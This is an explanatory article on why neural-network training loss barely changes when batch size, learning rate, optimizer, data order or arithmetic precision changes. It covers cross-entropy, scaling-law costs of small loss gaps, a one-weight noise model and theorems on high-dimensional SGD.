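# Why training loss can stay the same when the training procedure changes

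## What a loss curve measures

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights to fit the function's outputs to a body of data. People who run a training job usually track it with a single number, the loss, which measures how badly the network predicts. A loss curve plots the loss against the number of training steps. It typically falls steeply at first and then flattens.

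Changing the batch size, optimizer, random seed or number format can produce different weights while leaving the loss curve almost unchanged. A hardware fault can have the same effect. Whether such a change matters depends on what the loss measures and what it leaves out.

### From one token to a curve

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in a text, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the example prefix "LLM pretraining is", where the correct next token is "important". If the model gives the correct token probability p, its loss on that token is −log p, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. The loss is 0 when p is 1, 0.69 nats when p is 1/2, and 4.61 nats when p is 1/100, and it grows without limit as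 p approaches zero.

The loss on a set of N tokens is the average of these costs, which goes by the name of cross-entropy:

L(θ) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | the tokens before xᵢ; θ)

Here θ stands for all the weights and xᵢ for the i-th correct token. A model that always guessed evenly among about twenty tokens would have a loss of 3 nats (e³ ≈ 20). Image classifiers often use the same formula, with the correct label in place of the next token.

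Computing this average over a whole corpus before every adjustment would cost far too much, so training takes the data in batches, small samples that arrive one after another. The sequence of batches is the data stream. For each batch the computer works out the gradient, a list with one entry per weight that gives the rate at which the loss on that batch would rise if the weight went up. The simplest training rule, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), then moves every weight a little way against its entry:

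θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η gₜ

In this formula, gₜ is the gradient on batch t, and η, the learning rate, is a small number that sets the size of the step. If a weight's gradient entry is 0.2 and the learning rate is 0.01, the weight goes down by 0.002. The update then repeats with the next batch, often many thousands of times, and the resulting sequence of weights is the run's trajectory. Because each batch is only a sample, its gradient differs somewhat from the gradient over all the data. The part of the step that comes from this random difference is the update noise.

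An optimizer is a rule that turns gradients into weight updates, and SGD is one example. Adam divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient, which gives every weight its own step size. Muon updates a whole matrix of weights at once. It takes a running average of the matrix's gradient and evens out its singular values (the amounts by which a matrix stretches different directions), so the step is about equally strong in every direction the gradient covers. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) reports that AdamW, a variant of Adam, was long the standard for large language models and that Muon-type optimizers have begun to replace it. If two runs start from the same weights and see the same data stream, but one uses Adam and the other uses Muon, their weights differ after the first step.

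Zhang and colleagues treat the weights at any step as fully determined by the optimizer, the network's design and starting weights, and the data stream. A real run also depends on its arithmetic and hardware. Together, these make up the training procedure.

### Training loss, validation loss and repeated data

In conversation, "loss" can mean either training loss or validation loss. Training loss is computed on the batch that the next update will use, and validation loss is computed on text that is never used for training. How much the difference matters depends on how often the training data are repeated.

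In single-pass training, the model trains on each example once. Each batch's training loss is measured before the batch has influenced the weights, so the batch acts as held-out data, as Zhang and colleagues point out. Training and validation loss therefore measure nearly the same thing, provided that the texts come from the same kind of source. The training curve is just noisier, because each point comes from a different small batch of text.

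In many-pass training, the model trains on the same examples repeatedly, and each full pass through them is an epoch. The model can then lower its training loss by memorising the examples, without lowering its validation loss. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 150 million weights on 75 million tokens for 100 epochs. Its validation loss reached a minimum of 4.015 at epoch 16 and then rose for the rest of the run. They deliberately chose an extreme set-up, with about a fortieth of the text that the usual rule for allocating computing power would give a model of that size.

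Early large language models mostly went through their corpus once, as *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) recounts. Repetition has become more common as fresh text runs short, and *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (2025) describes training over several epochs as prevalent, mainly because high-quality sources are repeated. A small amount of repeated text is nearly as useful as fresh text. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) asked how much fresh text would have brought a model to the same held-out loss as a given amount of repeated text. In their main experiments, a token in its second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 fresh tokens. The average value of a repeated token fell to half that of a fresh one after four or five epochs in runs with up to 20 training tokens per weight, and after about ten epochs in runs with 300.

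A run that repeats its data once or twice still behaves much like a single pass, but from the second epoch on, its training loss no longer measures loss on unseen data. Results from single-pass training also may not carry over to many-pass training, or the reverse. *Beyond Implicit Bias* (Vyas, Morwani et al., 2023), which calls these online and offline learning, found that small batches could improve the final model in many-pass training but not in a single pass.

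### Weights, function, loss

To check whether two training runs produced the same model, we can compare the models' weights, their functions (the outputs each model gives for each input), or their average loss. Each comparison uses less information than the one before it.

Many different settings of a network's weights can produce the same outputs, so knowing the function a network computes is not enough to tell which setting produced it. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) uses the term neutral space for the set of all weights that give one particular function. This set can be infinite. *Taxonomizing local versus global structure in neural network loss landscapes* (2021) gives a simple example from networks built on ReLU units, which pass on positive signals unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Doubling all the weights in one layer and halving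 all the weights in the next changes every weight in both layers but leaves the network's outputs the same.

Distance between weights is therefore an unreliable guide to how much two networks' outputs differ. Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018), in *Measuring and regularizing networks in function space*, measured the distance between weights and the distance between outputs at points along training trajectories and found no simple relation between the two.

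Comparing functions directly requires choosing the inputs and what to compare. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, distinguish soft predictions, the full set of probabilities, from hard predictions, the single top answer. For hard predictions, the natural measure is the disagreement rate, the share of test inputs on which two models give different answers. For soft predictions, Vyas and colleagues use the total variation distance, ½ Σ |p − q|, where p and q are the probabilities the two models assign to each possible answer. This distance is 0 when the probabilities are identical and 1 when the models give no probability to any of the same answers.

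In *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, Konda (2026) compared the weights and classifications of 50 small networks that differed only in their random seed. Each network sorted elliptic curves, a kind of equation from number theory, into two classes. For each pair of networks, Konda tested blends of their weights at 21 points on the straight line between them. Accuracy at the worst point averaged only about 44 per cent, so the two sets of weights were plainly not near-copies. Part of that drop may come from neurons that do the same job in a different order, since Konda did not realign them first. Yet the networks disagreed on only 0.8 per cent of test curves on average.

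That last figure is a bit less impressive than it looks. Each network was right about 99 per cent of the time on a question with two possible answers, so no pair could have disagreed on much more than 2 per cent of the curves. But independent mistakes would have produced a disagreement rate close to that maximum, so the networks must have made roughly half of their mistakes on the same curves.

Computing the loss from the model's function discards two more kinds of information. The loss on a token depends only on the probability the model gives the correct answer, not on how it spreads the remaining probability over the wrong ones. Averaging the losses then removes the information about which tokens were easy and which were hard.

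Suppose a text opens with "Marie Curie was born in" and the correct continuation is "Warsaw, in 1867", which is four tokens if the comma counts as one. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Correct token | Model A: probability | Model A: loss (nats) | Model B: probability | Model B: loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warsaw | 1/2 | 0.693 | 1/16 | 2.773 |
| , | 1/4 | 1.386 | 1/2 | 0.693 |
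| in | 1/2 | 0.693 | 1/4 | 1.386 |
| 1867 | 1/16 | 2.773 | 1/2 | 0.693 |
| Mean | | 1.386 | | 1.386 |

The two models have different losses on every token but exactly the same mean, because adding logarithms amounts to multiplying probabilities, and both columns of probabilities multiply to 1/256. But a user would notice the difference. Given the preceding words, model A produces the right city half the time and the right year one time in sixteen, and model B does the reverse. On the first token, their total variation distance is at least 7/16. A third model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/4 would also have a mean loss of 1.386. Model A's loss would stay the same even if all the probability it gives to 1868, a wrong year, moved to 1492, which is also wrong.

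Two models of the same design with identical weights compute the same function, apart from rounding. Models that compute the same function have the same loss on any text, so a difference in loss on the same text proves that their functions differ. Equal loss does not prove that their functions are the same.

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes training and test loss as macroscopic, a term from physics, because both aggregate over many samples. The temperature of a gas is macroscopic because it reflects the average energy of the molecules' motion, and countless arrangements of molecules share one temperature. Loss resembles temperature only in this averaging. In the dictionary of physical analogies in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026), loss corresponds to energy, and update noise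 corresponds to temperature.

### Matching curves, equal losses and identical models

An engineer who reports that a change "made no difference" to training could mean that the loss curves matched along the way, that the final losses were equal, or that the two runs produced the same model. People often conflate these claims, but each can be true without the next.

Two loss curves can have the same shape but different heights, so a claim that they match should specify which is meant. Zhang and colleagues trained language models of 124 million weights with six optimizers, from the same starting weights and on the same data stream. After 2,000 steps, the training curves had nearly the same shape, down to the individual bumps. They split the change in training loss from one step to the next into the effect of the update and the effect of moving to an easier or harder batch. The batch effect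 was about fifty times as large. The fine detail of a training curve therefore mostly reflects the order of the data, and runs that share a data stream tend to share their bumps. At step 10,000, the validation losses of the Adam and Muon models differed by about 0.07 nats, with nearly the same gap on every batch. This means that one model gave the correct tokens about 7 per cent more probability than the other, on a geometric average.

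Runs with different training histories can also reach the same loss. When Vyas and colleagues raised the batch size partway through training an image classifier, its loss dropped and then followed the curve of a run that had used large batches from the start.

Two different models can have the same loss even within a single run. In the many-pass experiment of Chen and colleagues, validation loss fell until epoch 16 and then rose, so it must have passed through some values twice. Two checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) could therefore have the same validation loss, even though one model was still improving on unseen text and the other was well into memorising its training data. Their training losses would very likely differ. In single-pass training, comparing both losses adds little because training loss and validation loss carry nearly the same information.

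## Which training changes leave the loss nearly unchanged

When engineers say that a change left the loss unchanged, they usually mean that the difference was too small to see on a plot, which can be anything from a few thousandths of a nat to several hundredths. They can change the batch size, learning rate, optimizer, data order and number format within some range and barely affect the final loss. For most of these, going past a limit makes the loss rise sharply or the run fail.

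### Batch size and learning rate

Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes how the company built SmolLM3, a language model with 3 billion weights. The engineers tried batches of 2 to 4 million tokens and found minimal impact on the loss or on performance in other tasks. They chose 2.36 million because that size ran fastest on their machines.

Training on the same text with batches of 4 million tokens instead of 2 million halves the number of updates, so the two runs follow quite different trajectories. They can still reach much the same loss because the noise in individual updates largely averages out. Above the critical batch size, however, a model needs more text to reach the same loss. The learning rate usually has to change with the batch size. Averaging over B examples divides the variance of the gradient by B, so the variance of an SGD step is proportional to η²/B.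 Making the batch k times larger and multiplying the learning rate by √k keeps this variance constant. Hugging Face also describes a practical test from Merrill and colleagues, which involves splitting a run in two, giving one branch the larger batch and a rescaled learning rate, and adopting the change only if the two loss curves line up.

In a sweep on a model of 1 billion weights, the company's engineers got comparable results from learning rates of 0.0005 and 0.005, a tenfold difference. At 0.0001 the model learned much more slowly, and at 0.05 the loss shot up almost at once and never recovered. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, give exact figures for a smaller model, which had 130 million weights and trained on about 2 billion tokens with AdamW:

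| Peak learning rate | Final validation loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0.004 | 3.550 |
| 0.008 | 3.529 |
| 0.016 | 3.538 |
| 0.032 | 7.781 |

Doubling the best learning rate raised the loss by 0.009 nats, but doubling it again made training fail, with a loss of 7.781. That loss corresponds to guessing evenly among about 2,400 tokens, compared with about 34 for a loss of 3.529. Some other settings barely affect the loss. Wen and colleagues varied ε, the tiny constant that prevents division by zero in Adam's formula, across fifteen powers of ten, and the loss changed by no more than 0.002 nats.

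How broad the optimum looks depends on how much extra loss we accept. Researchers who fit rules for choosing these settings typically accept any run whose validation loss is within a small margin of the best. Hugging Face gives 0.25 per cent as an example, which is 0.0075 nats at a loss of 3 nats. Wen and colleagues used a margin of 0.0064 nats. In the table above, the learning rates of 0.004 and 0.016 fall outside both margins, though 0.016 only narrowly misses the looser one. On a plot with a vertical axis from 3 to 10 nats, the three successful runs would look alike.

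Most runs also vary the learning rate over time. A cosine schedule lowers it gradually, while a warmup-stable-decay schedule holds it constant for most of the run and lowers it quickly near the end. Hugging Face found that the two gave similar final results. The cosine run had the lower loss until the other run began its decay and caught up, so comparing them halfway through would have been misleading. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) found the cosine schedule better for most optimizers, by a margin generally equivalent to less than 5 per cent of the computing power.

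### Optimizers

Changing the optimizer changes every update, but well-tuned optimizers reach similar losses. Wen and colleagues compared eleven optimizers, tuning each separately. With ten of them, models with 520 million weights reached losses between 2.899 and 2.915 nats after training on 85 billion tokens. AdamW reached 2.913 and Muon 2.900. After 10 billion tokens, the spread was wider, at 0.039 nats.

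The results are this close only because each optimizer was tuned separately. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, worked best at about 0.1 for AdamW and about 0.6 for Lion, an optimizer that uses only the sign of each entry in an averaged gradient. Using the same value for both would have put one of them at a disadvantage. Wen and colleagues also took a widely copied AdamW recipe and raised only its learning rate, which nearly doubled the training speed of a model with 100 million weights. No other optimizer in their study trained more than 1.4 times as fast as well-tuned AdamW.

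Batch size also affects how optimizers compare. Semenov and colleagues, who trained about 2,900 models, found that Lion and similar optimizers did poorly with batches of 16,000 tokens but improved greatly with batches eight times as large and the same total amount of text. Another optimizer, Sophia, diverged on long runs with small batches.

Semenov and colleagues ranked MARS, a variant of AdamW that reduces update noise, above Muon in their benchmark, while Wen and colleagues found the reverse. Wen's group attributes the difference largely to batch size, because reducing noise should help most when batches are small. But in Semenov's benchmark, MARS did poorly with the smallest batches and improved with larger ones, which doesn't fit that explanation very well. Wen's group also points to tuning, since it searched higher learning rates for the larger models and tuned Muon's settings more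 finely. This explanation seems more likely, because small differences in tuning can change the ranking when optimizers perform this similarly.

Stability may matter more than reducing the loss by another hundredth of a nat. In Hugging Face's tests on models with 1 billion weights, a tuned Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW. At 3 billion weights, training with Muon diverged more often, possibly because of a fault in how the software divided the model among processors, and the engineers went back to AdamW.

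### The order of the data

Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, changed only the order of the training text. They split the Pile, a large mixed text collection, into samples of 2,048 tokens and trained models with 14 million to 410 million weights on 300 billion tokens. They trained one version of each model on the samples in random order and the others on the same samples sorted by the average age at which people learn the words, by how common the words are, or by the variety of verbs.

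The orderings looked similar between 10 and 60 billion tokens. As training continued towards 300 billion, their results diverged in the small models. Random order did worse, with its loss falling at first and then starting to rise. In models of up to 160 million weights, the final layer also degenerated as a few directions came to dominate its matrix, which the sorted orders largely avoided. The differences were smaller at 410 million weights, and a comparison of two orderings at 1 billion weights followed the same trend.

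In a shorter experiment, order would have appeared to make no difference at any size. Even with the longer one, the cause is still unclear, because sorting by word statistics also sorts by source. The word-frequency order, for instance, put more computer code early and more web text late. The orderings may also differ in ways that the average loss doesn't show. At 410 million weights, the four models scored between 64 and 79 per cent on a grammar test about where words such as "ever" can appear in sentences with "only", and the random-order model scored highest. Each ordering was run only once at that size, so some of the difference could come from the random seed.

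Training curves are a poor way to compare data orderings because the scores used to sort the samples correlate with how hard each sample is to predict (average correlations range from 0.62 to 0.76). A sorted run gets easier batches first, so its training curve would differ from a random-order run's even if the two models were equally good at every step. A fair comparison requires measuring both models' loss on the same held-out text.

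Data order can also change which learning rate works best. Wen and colleagues note that the code behind an earlier evaluation of Sophia did not fully shuffle its data, which made AdamW's best learning rate much lower than with proper shuffling.

### Low-precision arithmetic

Large models commonly train in BF16, a format that uses 16 bits per number. Formats with 8 or 4 bits make the big matrix multiplications faster but round numbers more coarsely. The 4-bit format FP4 can represent only the magnitudes 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or minus sign, so the software stores a shared scale for each small block of numbers.

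*Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (Hu, 2026) describes a version in which 32 numbers share a scale that must be a power of two. If the largest number in the block is 10, the scale is 16, and the software multiplies each number by 6/16 before rounding. The 10 becomes 3.75, rounds to 4 and is converted back to 10.67. A 1 in the same block becomes 0.375, rounds to 0.5 and is converted back to 1.33. Errors of this size affect very many values at every step.

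With 8 bits, the effect on the loss can be tiny. *Recipes for Pre-training LLMs with MXFP8* (2025) compares BF16 with an 8-bit format on a model of 8 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens. The validation perplexities of the two runs differed by less than 0.50 per cent throughout. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, so this is a gap of less than 0.005 nats. (A gap of 0.50 per cent in the loss itself would be more than twice as large at a loss of 2.3 nats, so it pays to check which percentage an author means.)

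*A Comprehensive FP8 Training Recipe for Reasoning-Enhanced Language Models* (2025) likewise found almost identical loss curves with and without 8-bit arithmetic when a model of 1.5 billion weights was trained on a further 160 billion tokens. The paper concludes that 8-bit arithmetic "does not alter the underlying learning dynamics", but matching loss curves are not enough to show this.

The developers of Apertus, an open multilingual model, switched its 8-billion-weight version to 8-bit arithmetic after about 8 trillion tokens. *Apertus* (2025) reports that training stayed stable for 300 billion more tokens before the loss rose substantially, and the developers undid the change. A trial of 160 billion tokens would have ended well before the rise. The developers later got more stable 8-bit training by moving the layers that normalise the network's internal signals, so stability depends on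 the network's design as well as the number of bits.

FP4 leaves a gap that careful measurement can pick up:

- *Full-Stack FP4* (2026) reports final training losses of 2.286 nats in FP4 and 2.267 in BF16 for a model of 3 billion weights after 64 billion tokens. The difference is 0.019 nats, or 0.84 per cent.
- *Rethinking Shrinkage Bias in LLM FP4 Pretraining* (2026) found gaps of 0.97, 1.85 and 1.39 per cent at 1.5, 7.9 and 124 billion weights with its improved recipe. With a standard one, the gaps were 1.26, 2.36 and 1.73 per cent.
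- Hu trained a model of 8 billion weights on up to 160 billion tokens and ended between 0.87 and 2.11 per cent above BF16, depending on the recipe.

Small gaps may also grow. In *OPEN-1B* (2026), which used 8-bit integers, the loss slowly drifted away from that of a BF16 run. The two runs used different software, so the number format may not explain all of the drift. Their z-loss curves separated much more clearly. Z-loss is an extra penalty that discourages the model's raw output scores from growing too large.

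### What does move the loss

Model size and the amount of training affect the loss much more than the choice of optimizer does. In the AdamW runs of Wen and colleagues, increasing the training text for the 520-million-weight model from 10 to 85 billion tokens lowered its loss from 3.110 to 2.913 nats. That drop is about twelve times the final spread in loss among optimizers. With 10 billion tokens, increasing the model size from 130 to 520 million weights lowered the loss by 0.212 nats.

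The source of the data affects both what a model learns and how predictable the text is. Elgaar and Amiri's models had a lower average loss on computer code and scientific preprints than on web pages or Wikipedia. Training loss can therefore drop just because the run has moved on to more predictable text. The 8-bit comparison on 15 trillion tokens switched to a different mixture of text 60 per cent of the way through, which doesn't distort the comparison as long as both runs switch at the same point. Hugging Face's engineers say that, in their experience, the biggest gains in performance usually come from choosing better data.

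### What a small gap costs

A gap of 0.01 nats sounds negligible beside these effects, but reductions in loss are expensive. A common way to estimate the price is a scaling law, a formula fitted to many training runs:

L = E + aC^(−b)

C is the amount of computation, E is the loss that would remain however much computation we spent, and a and b are constants. Differentiating with respect to the logarithm of C gives

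dL/d(ln C) = −b · aC^(−b) = −b(L − E)

To close a small gap ΔL, we therefore have to multiply the computation by about

exp(ΔL / (b(L − E)))

Wen and colleagues fitted a related formula to their AdamW runs, with separate terms for the number of weights, N, and the number of training tokens, D:

L = 21.43 N^(−0.1555) + 276.4 D^(−0.2804) + 1.732

Computation is roughly proportional to N × D. When we divide it optimally between weights and tokens, both terms shrink at the same rate, with a combined exponent of b = (0.1555 × 0.2804)/(0.1555 + 0.2804) ≈ 0.10. Their 520-million-weight model had a loss of 3.110 nats after 10 billion tokens, so L − E was about 1.38. The table gives the resulting compute factors at this loss and at two lower ones.

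| Gap (nats) | L − E = 1.38 | L − E = 1.0 | L − E = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.07 | 1.11 | 1.22 |
| 0.02 | 1.16 | 1.22 | 1.49 |
| 0.07 | 1.66 | 2.01 | 4.06 |

At a loss of 3.110 nats, a gap of 0.01 is equivalent to about 7 per cent more computation, and a gap of 0.07, about the size of the one between the Adam and Muon models of Zhang and colleagues, is equivalent to about 66 per cent more. Even the 0.25 per cent band for near-optimal settings is equivalent to about 6 per cent more computation. The same gap is equivalent to a larger increase in computation as the loss approaches E. These figures are rough, because E and b depend on the text and the design of the model, and the fit covers models of at most 1.2 billion weights.

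This helps explain why the gap between optimizers can shrink in nats without becoming less important. If a better optimizer lowers a and leaves b alone, the gap shrinks in proportion to L − E, but the saving in computation stays the same. *Optimizer-Dependent Training Dynamics Converge to the Same One-Third Optimal Data Scaling* (Lee, Basil and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in a single-layer toy model. SGD and Adam produced differently shaped loss curves, but with the best learning rate for each amount of data, the loss fell in proportion to D^(−1/3) for both. Results for five other optimizers were consistent with the same exponent.

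Full-sized networks may not follow such a simple pattern. Wen and colleagues fitted different exponents for AdamW and Muon and predicted that Muon would fall slightly behind at 7 billion weights. But their formulas give both optimizers a loss of about 2.57 nats at that size, and the difference of roughly 0.002 nats is smaller than the typical error of either fit, so the prediction could easily be wrong.

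In low-precision training, the higher loss has to be weighed against the gain in speed. Hu's recipe with a gap of 2.11 per cent processed text 1.98 times as fast as BF16. Suppose that the BF16 run ended at 2.3 nats, which makes the gap about 0.049 nats, and that b is 0.10. Either recipe could then be better, depending on L − E, even though the two loss curves would look the same. If L − E is 1.0, the faster recipe needs about 1.6 times as much computation to match BF16's loss, so it still gets there sooner. If L − E is 0.5, it needs about 2.6 times as much, and BF16 is the better choice.

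## How noise in the updates averages out

Smaller batches and coarser arithmetic add noise to every update in a training run, and a long run can have hundreds of thousands of updates. Each update partly corrects the errors of earlier ones, so the noise mostly doesn't accumulate. If it did, the loss would be much higher. A model with a single weight is enough to show how this works and to calculate how much the remaining error raises the loss.

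### A model with one weight

Suppose the loss depends on one weight, w:

L(w) = hw²/2

The graph of this function is a bowl with its lowest point at w = 0. The constant h is the curvature, and a larger h means steeper sides. The exact gradient is hw, but a batch gives hw + ξ, where ξ is the update noise. We assume that ξ averages zero, has variance σ² and is independent from one step to the next. An SGD step is then

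w ← w − η(hw + ξ) = (1 − ηh)w − ηξ

Each step shrinks w by the factor 1 − ηh and adds random noise, −ηξ. Because the noise averages zero, the mean of w over many runs after t steps is (1 − ηh)ᵗw₀, where w₀ is the starting value. A run without noise would follow the same path.

Individual runs wander around the path but stay close to it. With h = 1 and η = 0.1, a noise value of 1 displaces w by 0.1. This displacement shrinks to 0.035 after ten steps and to 0.0005 after fifty. Noise from the last few dozen steps therefore still affects the weight, but earlier noise has almost no effect, however long the run has lasted.

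To find the cost, let V be the variance of w across runs. Each step multiplies V by (1 − ηh)² and adds η²σ². The two effects balance when

V = ησ² / (h(2 − ηh))

The average loss exceeds the noiseless loss by hV/2, which gives

excess loss = ησ² / (2(2 − ηh)) ≈ ησ²/4 when ηh is small

With h = 1, η = 0.1 and σ = 1, the excess is 0.026, and it doesn't grow with the number of steps. It also barely depends on the curvature, because in a steeper bowl a given displacement raises the loss more but shrinks faster.

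The excess loss from noise is proportional to the learning rate, so cutting the learning rate tenfold at the end of a run removes about nine tenths of it. This would explain why Hugging Face's warmup-stable-decay run lagged behind the cosine run until its learning rate began to fall. A gap between two loss curves halfway through training may also come only from a difference in noise, in which case most of it will disappear by the end.

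For a batch of B examples, σ² is proportional to 1/B, so the excess loss is proportional to η/B. If we multiply both the batch size and the learning rate by k, SGD has the same excess loss and makes the same progress per example, as long as ηh stays small. Multiplying the learning rate by only √k would lower the excess loss but slow the progress per example.

When noise dominates the gradient, √k is the better factor for scaling Adam's learning rate. Adam divides by the typical size of recent gradients, which falls by a factor of √k when the batch grows k-fold. Its steps towards the minimum therefore become √k times longer at the same learning rate, and multiplying the learning rate by √k makes them k times longer in total.

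### Random and systematic errors

Rounding or some other source might add a second random error to every gradient, independent of the batch noise and with 5 per cent of its standard deviation. The variances of independent errors add, so σ² would rise by a factor of 1 + 0.05² = 1.0025. If the batch noise was raising the loss by 0.1 nats, the new error would raise it by another 0.00025 nats, too little to see on a plot. Even an error as large as the batch noise would only double the loss due to noise, as halving the batch size would.

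An error that always points the same way is far more harmful. If every gradient contains a constant bias b, the update becomes

w ← w − η(hw + b + ξ)

The weight now settles around −b/h instead of 0, which costs an extra h(b/h)²/2 = b²/(2h). The learning rate does not appear in this expression, so lowering it doesn't help, and neither does a larger batch. Dividing by the cost of a random error of the same size gives a ratio of about 2/(ηh). When ηh is 0.01, the bias is 200 times as costly:

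| Size of error relative to batch noise | Cost if random (nats) | Cost if constant (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 0.00001 | 0.002 |
| 5 per cent | 0.00025 | 0.05 |
| 10 per cent | 0.001 | 0.2 |

The table assumes, as before, that the batch noise adds 0.1 nats to the loss. A constant bias eventually raises the loss most where the curvature is low, because the pull back towards the minimum is weak there. But this increase takes roughly 1/(ηh) steps to build up, so a short trial can miss it. Along a perfectly flat direction, the weight drifts indefinitely without affecting the loss.

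Some systematic errors are harmless in this model. If every gradient is 5 per cent too small, the effect is the same as lowering the learning rate by 5 per cent, and the weight still settles around 0. A systematic error changes where the weight settles only if the error is nonzero when the true gradient is zero.

Many real errors fall between independent and constant. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) notes that SGD noise can be correlated across steps. If the noise at successive steps has correlation ρ, and the correlation decays geometrically as the steps get further apart, the excess loss is about (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ) times what independent noise would give when ηh is small. This factor is 3 for ρ = 0.5 and 19 for ρ = 0.9. As ρ approaches 1, the noise becomes a constant bias for the length of the run.

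The average size of the errors from a faulty chip or a new number format is a poor guide to their effect on the loss. Two faults could produce errors of the same size, yet one could affect the loss two hundred times as much as the other, depending on whether the errors keep the same sign.

### Why every seed gives nearly the same curve

The calculation so far gives averages over many runs, but an engineer usually sees only one. With a single weight, we would learn little about the average from one run. If the noise is Gaussian, the excess loss at a given step has a standard deviation of √2 times its mean, so it varies widely from step to step and from run to run.

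Large models are much more predictable because their loss adds up contributions from many directions. Suppose d directions contribute equally and independently, each with mean excess loss m. The total has mean dm and standard deviation √(2d) m, so its relative spread is √(2/d). This is 14 per cent for 100 directions and 0.14 per cent for a million. With a million directions, a total excess loss from noise of 0.1 nats would vary by only about 0.00014 nats between seeds. In a real network, some directions contribute much more than others, so the effective number of directions is smaller than the number of weights.

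The weights do not converge in this way. In each direction, a run's displacement from the minimum has variance V, and the difference between two independent runs has variance 2V. The two models are therefore about √2 times as far from each other as either is from the minimum, no matter how many directions there are. Their losses match because each is displaced by a similar amount overall, though in a different direction.

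Real SGD noise is harder to analyse, because one batch disturbs all the directions at once and the noise shrinks as the predictions improve. Paquette, Lee and colleagues (2021) handled both complications in *SGD in the Large* for least-squares regression, which fits a weighted sum of d features to n target values by minimising the squared error. They proved that, as n and d grow in proportion, the largest gap between the loss curve of a single run and a fixed curve tends to zero over any fixed number of passes through the data.

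The fixed curve, ψ, solves

ψ(t) = z(t) + rγ² ∫₀ᵗ h₂(t − s) ψ(s) ds

Here t counts passes through the data, r is the ratio d/n, and γ is the learning rate multiplied by n when the batch is a single example. The first term, z(t), is the loss that noiseless training would have reached by time t. The integral adds up the noise from every earlier time s. That noise is proportional to ψ(s), the loss at the time, because larger prediction errors produce noisier gradients. The function h₂(t − s) describes how much of the noise survives until t, and it depends only on the learning rate and the distribution of curvatures:

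h₂(t) = ∫ x² e^(−2γtx) dμ(x)

where μ is the distribution of curvatures x across the directions.

The random seed and the order of the data don't appear in these equations. Neither does batch size, provided that the batch is a tiny fraction of the data set and the learning rate rises in proportion to batch size. The learning rate does appear, so the theorem doesn't imply that runs with different learning rates have the same curve.

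The proof relies on the randomness in the updates being spread over many directions. The theorem assumes that the data are symmetric, with no preferred directions, so only a small part of each update lies along any direction chosen beforehand. This would not be true of a data set in which a few examples dominated the gradient. Still, the result seems to hold beyond the theorem's assumptions. In simulations with 1,000 examples, the predicted curve closely matched SGD at several learning rates, even when the features came from a layer of random neurons that violated the symmetry assumption.

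In *Homogenization of SGD in high-dimensions* (2022), Paquette, Paquette and colleagues replaced the symmetry assumption with a weaker one and allowed the learning rate to vary over time. They ran SGD ten times on problems of several sizes, and the band containing 80 per cent of the runs narrowed as the problems grew. They also tested the theory on 4,000 images of handwritten digits from MNIST, using 2,000 random features, and a single run at each learning rate followed the predicted curve. In their simulated problems, the loss on unseen data varied more between runs than the training loss did, so seeds that agree closely on training loss may agree less closely on unseen data.

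Their method compares SGD with a continuous random process that is easier to analyse. The two processes have nearly the same loss at every moment, but the researchers do not expect the two sets of weights to be close. The processes match only in summary quantities such as the loss, which reduce all the weights to one number.

In least-squares regression, the predictions are linear in the weights and the loss is a single bowl. *High-dimensional Limit of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks* (García Malaxechebarría, Paquette and colleagues, 2026) studies a model closer to neural networks, in which each regression coefficient is the product of two trainable weights and the loss is no longer a simple bowl. With fresh data at every step, the loss and the average curvature during a single run still each converge to a fixed curve as the number of weights grows. The result covers large learning rates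 but requires Gaussian data. No theorem of this kind covers a full-sized language model, though the 2021 paper cites earlier experiments in which the loss of neural networks also varied little between runs.

### The golden path hypothesis

A real network's loss has many valleys, and noise could determine which one a run ends up in. Vyas and colleagues call this possibility a "fork in the road". Their alternative, the golden path hypothesis, is that SGD in single-pass training follows roughly the same route as noiseless gradient descent. Noise would then slow the run down and raise its loss without changing its route.

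A theorem shows that noise in the updates averages out for a bowl in any number of dimensions. It assumes the loss is wᵀHw, where H is a matrix of curvatures, and the noise is Gaussian with mean zero and the same variance in every direction. Under any fixed learning-rate schedule, the average weights equal the noiseless weights at every step, and more noise never lowers the expected loss.

The proof follows the one-weight calculation. Writing out all the updates splits the loss into three terms. The first is the loss of the noiseless run. The second multiplies the noise by the noiseless weights, so it averages to zero. The third contains products of pairs of noise values. Only the squares have nonzero averages, so the average of this term is proportional to σ².

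A bowl has no forks, so the theorem can't rule them out in a neural network. For that, Vyas and colleagues ran experiments with three models, training each on abundant data and on a small data set that it saw many times:

| Model | Data | Optimizer | Small data set |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, an image classifier | CIFAR-5m, about 5 million synthetic images in ten classes | SGD with momentum | 50,000 images |
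| ConvNext-T, an image classifier | ImageNet, a large collection of photographs | AdamW | 128,000 images |
| GPT-2-small, a language model with 124 million weights | C4, a collection of web text | Adam | About 100 million tokens |

ImageNet is too small for a long single pass, so the ImageNet experiments approximated one with ten epochs of randomly cropped and flipped images.

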